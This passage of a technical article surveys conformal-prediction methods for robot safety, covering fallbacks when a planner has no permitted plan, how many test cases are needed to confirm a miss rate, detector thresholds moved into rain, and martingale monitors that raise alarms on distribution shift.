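A planner that gets stuck in only some runs still affects the guarantee. Suppose the error level for a run is 10% and the planner is left with no permitted plan in 20% of runs. The sets ensure that the probability of a run having a permitted plan throughout and still ending in a collision is at most 10%. Without a safe fallback, the runs where the planner gets stuck could all end in collisions too, so the overall collision rate could be as high as 30%.

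One common fallback is to allow violations but penalize them heavily, as Lindemann and colleagues did. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans for a robot balancing on a ball, does the same because its margins grow with each predicted step and can leave no permitted plan. The robot then keeps moving, but without the full margin.

If the solver fails, Safe-Ballbot continues with its previous plan. Whether this is safe depends on which predictions the calibration covers. The closed-loop proof by Lindemann and colleagues covers only one-step predictions, so it doesn't cover the later steps of an old plan. The score that Rahaman and colleagues use covers every prediction made at every step, so an old plan remains safe until its last step, at the same error level.

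Covering all the predictions at once can also prevent the planner from getting stuck without a permitted plan. If the old and new prediction sets both contain the pedestrian, so does their overlap, and the planner needs to avoid only the overlap. The old plan already avoids it, because the overlap is part of the old set. If that plan lasts until the end of the mission, the robot always has a permitted plan.

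*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) describes a controller that always has a permitted plan during a mission. In one pedestrian scene, it could still find a plan when the controller of Lindemann and colleagues could not, because a target that had looked safe at the start looked unsafe two steps later. Its prediction regions were also tighter, containing 973 of 1,000 test paths, compared with 984 for the Lindemann controller. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for robots with linear dynamics and random disturbances.

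Another option is to prepare a backup manoeuvre in advance. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) does this for obstacles hidden from view and proves that the backup command always satisfies the filter's constraints from any state where the robot can still recover. The proof covers only hidden movements that the robot's prediction includes. SARA shield's backup is a full stop, which suits an arm. Stopping is a weaker fallback for a delivery robot, because a person can still walk into the robot, and an aircraft in flight cannot use it.

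### The remaining conditions

The prediction sets must also be valid for everything that could cause a collision. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) explicitly requires coverage over the whole planning horizon for all obstacles the planner considers. That requirement leaves out pedestrians the detector misses, and Dixit and colleagues' whole-room calibration covers missed obstacles only if they stay still. An engineer could combine a set for detection errors with one for prediction errors. If each fails in at most 5% of runs, both hold in at least 90% of runs.

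The robot must also move as the planner expects. In the CARLA test, the planner's model of the car was inaccurate, and the prediction sets covered only the pedestrians. Safe-Ballbot adds a separate margin for the difference between planned and actual motion. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses an online conformal method to estimate unknown motion noise inside a barrier function.

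A plan can also satisfy the distance constraint at two consecutive checks and still pass too close to someone in between, unless the margin allows for the car's movement in that time. The planner in the CARLA test checked distances every half second, so a car at 5 m/s would travel 2.5 m between checks.

Finally, Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how pedestrians move. They suggest that this is roughly true of a car that drives cautiously. It is less plausible in a narrow corridor, where a pedestrian may step aside to let the robot pass and both may choose the same side. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work. Robust sets can cover these reactions if the engineer knows how far they shift the prediction errors, but recordings of people walking without a robot nearby don't contain that information.

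## How can one tell whether the guarantee holds in a new condition?

An engineer can check whether a guarantee holds in a new condition by collecting labelled data there before deployment and counting the errors, but this only covers conditions that someone thought to record. During deployment, a monitor can compare incoming data with older data and raise an alarm when they differ, even in conditions that no one foresaw. It usually has no labels, though, so it can't count errors.

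### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a robot's miss rate in fog is at most 10%. If the true rate is just above 10%, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent test cases is about 0.9ⁿ. For n = 29 this is 4.7%, so 29 cases without a miss rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. For a limit α and an error probability δ, the smallest sufficient number is

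n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in the new condition is below 10%, one needs at least 29 independent test cases with no misses. A 1% limit needs at least 299 such cases, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 2,995. If there is a single miss, the minimum for the 10% limit rises from 29 cases to 46.

To pass the test reliably, the robot also needs a true miss rate below the 10% limit. Even at 5%, it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 cases without a miss. If its miss rate is exactly 10%, a valid test will confirm the limit at most 5% of the time, however much data the engineer collects. The engineer therefore has to calibrate for a lower miss rate than the one the test is meant to confirm.

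Keeping the total error probability at 5% across ten conditions requires setting δ = 0.005 for each test. This raises the number of cases needed per condition for a 1% limit from 299 to 528, which is less than double.

### Moving a threshold into rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran such tests on a car detector for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector combines four networks and has two measures of uncertainty. One rises when the networks' boxes for a car differ more in position and size, and the other when their confidence scores for the car are lower. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The limit applies to the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames.

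Patel and Jung chose each threshold in one condition with *Learn then Test* and used it unchanged in another. They moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. For each move, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections in the new condition. They counted the limit as met if the whole interval was within it, not met if the whole interval was above it, and undetermined otherwise.

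Of 240 tests at limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, 168 gave a decision when every frame was counted as an independent case. At the 1% limit, the threshold on box disagreement failed in all five random splits of the data after the move from nuScenes to KITTI. At the 10% limit, at least one uncertainty measure failed in at least four of the five splits after each of the moves from near to far and from clear weather to rain. The reverse moves met the 10% limit in every split.

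A threshold can meet the limit by rejecting almost every detection, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. The moved thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit on missed objects.

### Why frames overstate the evidence

Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a detector that mistakes a bush for a car in one frame will probably do so in the next few. The 968 rain frames come from only 24 recordings of about 20 seconds each. If all the frames in a recording were alike, the 968 frames would provide only as much information as 24 independent frames.

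When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one case, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a decision. All five were on nuScenes and met the 10% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because it can err in either direction, and each error must have a probability of at most 2.5%. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and KITTI's has 45. The rain recordings were too few even for the 10% limit.

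The results in rain are therefore some evidence that the guarantee fails there, but not enough to establish it at the stated confidence. Even separate recordings may not be independent, since some come from the same car on the same day. An engineer who sets separate camera thresholds for fog and night, as Taylor and colleagues did, would need enough independent recordings of each condition.

### Why the ranking measure missed the failure

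Engineers often judge an uncertainty measure by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows three moves after which thresholds exceeded a limit in the frame-based tests.

| Move | AUROC | Wrong detections before applying the threshold |
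|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, yet the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. This is possible because the AUROC doesn't depend on how many detections are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 are wrong, that share rises to 15% with the same quality of ranking. In Patel and Jung's data, a change in how the wrong detections were spread over the frames raised the average further. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

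The AUROC was much higher on KITTI than on nuScenes, but the threshold set on nuScenes still failed on KITTI. Correct detections had a typical uncertainty of 0.23 on nuScenes but only 0.12 on KITTI, so the threshold was too lenient on KITTI and accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

### A running bet that nothing has changed

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is compared with n calibration scores:

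p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one)/(n + 1).

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new example's score, its p-value is 0.05. When the data are exchangeable, a p-value of 0.05 or less has a probability of at most 5%, by the same rank argument that gives coverage. Without labels, the monitor can't compute the model's error, so it scores how unusual the input looks, for example by its distance from the training images.

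One small p-value is weak evidence of a change, so a test martingale combines many. Its value is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the next p-value will be small. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p at each step, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and one of 0.81 by 0.56. If the data haven't changed and the p-values are independent and uniform, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. After a lasting change, small p-values become common and the wealth grows quickly.

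The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens without a change is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. For example, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, because their average wealth when they stop is at most $1. The bound limits only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the data are unchanged.

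The bet above takes longer to detect a change after a long quiet period, because the gambler typically loses about 18% of the wealth at each ordinary step and has to win it back after the change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this loss by saving part of the starting wealth for new bets at every later step. In a test where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, their median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. They also prove that if the false-alarm bound must hold forever, the delay has to grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

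### How long robots waited for an alarm

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) tests a monitor on a robot that floats over a granite table and uses a camera to dock at a target. After each run, the researchers stuck another white strip over the target. The monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30. Two conformal martingales based on distances between images raised no alarm before that failure.

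One monitor uses a network that takes one old and one new image and predicts which is newer. If conditions have not changed, it is right half the time. The monitor tracks evidence of a change with a score called wealth, which starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 runs. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at dusk, the average delay before the alarm was 14 runs, compared with 161 for the standard conformal martingale, which also missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. With no change, this monitor raised 2 false alarms in 300 trials, within its 1% bound.

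Luo and colleagues use only one image per run to keep the data exchangeable, so their monitor is too slow to stop a robot that has just driven into fog. It can warn the operator before later runs, and a fleet would collect the 13 runs sooner than a single robot.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, monitored single frames in a simulated emergency-braking test. Their alarm came 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 seconds) after the rain became heavier than in training. A car at 90 km/h travels 15 to 26 m in that time. The monitor detected the heavy rain in all 92 runs that had it and raised 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 ordinary runs, depending on the settings.

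These false-alarm rates don't come from Ville's inequality. Neighbouring frames are similar, so a martingale can keep growing on an ordinary drive. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore limited one version to the last 5 to 20 frames and tuned the alarm thresholds by trial and error. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) handles dependence by betting against a model of how the system moves from one state to the next. This method doesn't need exchangeability, but the engineer has to supply the model.

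### Unusual images and wrong answers

An input monitor can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In one ordinary drive, a speed-limit sign lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the monitor with black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

Missing a shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. An input monitor can't detect a switch to smaller pallets that look the same, and a monitor of the network's confidence can't detect a lorry that the network confidently labels as a wall. Liu and colleagues state this limit for their method, which can detect a change only if it affects the monitored score. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a separate p-value for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, but computing it requires labels,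 which a robot rarely gets during a run.

A monitor can predict failure instead of novelty. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to give a failure score to a robot's recent behaviour and calibrates the alarm threshold on successful runs. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, since the calibration data contain no failed runs.

### Learning from flights that a person stopped

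Limiting missed failures requires a calibration set that contains failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) collects them by having a person watch simulated drone flights and stop any that become unsafe. Each state at which the person stops a flight is a calibration example. The score of a new state is its distance to the nearest recorded unsafe state minus its distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger, and the warning region contains all states whose scores are at or below the calibrated threshold.

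If a new flight reaches a state where the person would stop it, the probability that the drone gives no warning is at most α. This holds for the whole flight because the warning system only needs to recognise the state at which the person would step in. Twenty-five unsafe flights are enough for any α of at least 1/26. The method doesn't limit false alarms. In a test with a camera-controlled drone flying through a gate, average miss rates stayed within their targets for every image encoding.

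The p-value has the opposite meaning here, since a high value means that the state resembles past unsafe ones. Feldman and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, tracking the p-values of newly collected unsafe states with a martingale, which would grow if the failures started to differ from past ones. Such a monitor would respond to actual failures instead of unusual images, but only after several failures had occurred.

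They also apply the general bound on coverage loss, with equal weights, to the unsafe states. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states, and N is the number of recorded ones, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²).

The published theorem reverses the inequality sign, but its proof gives this lower bound. With N = 25, α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is about 77%, compared with 85% from the simpler bound 1 − α − d.

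Only a change in the unsafe states affects this bound. In a simulation with two groups of pillars, Feldman and colleagues changed how often the drone started near each group. When the recorded failures included collisions with both groups, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target. When the recorded failures included collisions with only one group, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions with the other group became more common.

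### What a robot can do after an alarm

Slowing down gives the robot more time to react and shortens its stopping distance, but it helps only if the robot eventually notices the obstacle, perhaps from closer up. Stopping works only if the alarm comes early enough and standing still is safe, which it isn't in a lane of fast traffic.

Widening the margins works only if the detector has found the object and someone knows how much wider to make them. A martingale doesn't supply this number, because its wealth measures the evidence for a change, not the size of the errors. A small change that lasts a long time can produce the same wealth as a large one that has just begun.

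Asking for help works only if a person is available in time and can see what the robot can't. The person's answer can also be used as a label for recalibration. Switching to another sensor works only if the same conditions don't affect both sensors.

Feldman and colleagues tested a backup controller that steers a drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight when its planned path enters the warning region. In 50 simulated flights, the collision rate was 14%, compared with 52% for the original controller. The method assumes that a safe path is close enough to reach and that the obstacles haven't moved.

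Forbidding the drone to enter the warning region worked less well, with collisions in 32% of flights. The constraint changed the drone's routes, another case of closed-loop shift, and its collisions moved to the corners of the obstacles, outside the region. The backup controller avoids this shift before the alarm, because until then the drone flies exactly as it did during calibration.

An engineer needs to know the cause to make a longer-term repair. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, ran one monitor on a simulated aircraft's camera images and another on its position and heading relative to the runway's centreline. If the image monitor raised an alarm first, that pointed to a faulty camera, and if the position monitor did, that pointed to a new airport. The table shows the mean squared error of the aircraft's estimates, which was 0.17 before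 either change.

| Change | No repair | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.428 (retrain) | 0.175 (replace camera) |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.759 (replace camera) | 0.225 (retrain) |

Retraining also changes the network's errors, so the engineer has to calibrate again on new labelled data before the robot can use its margins.
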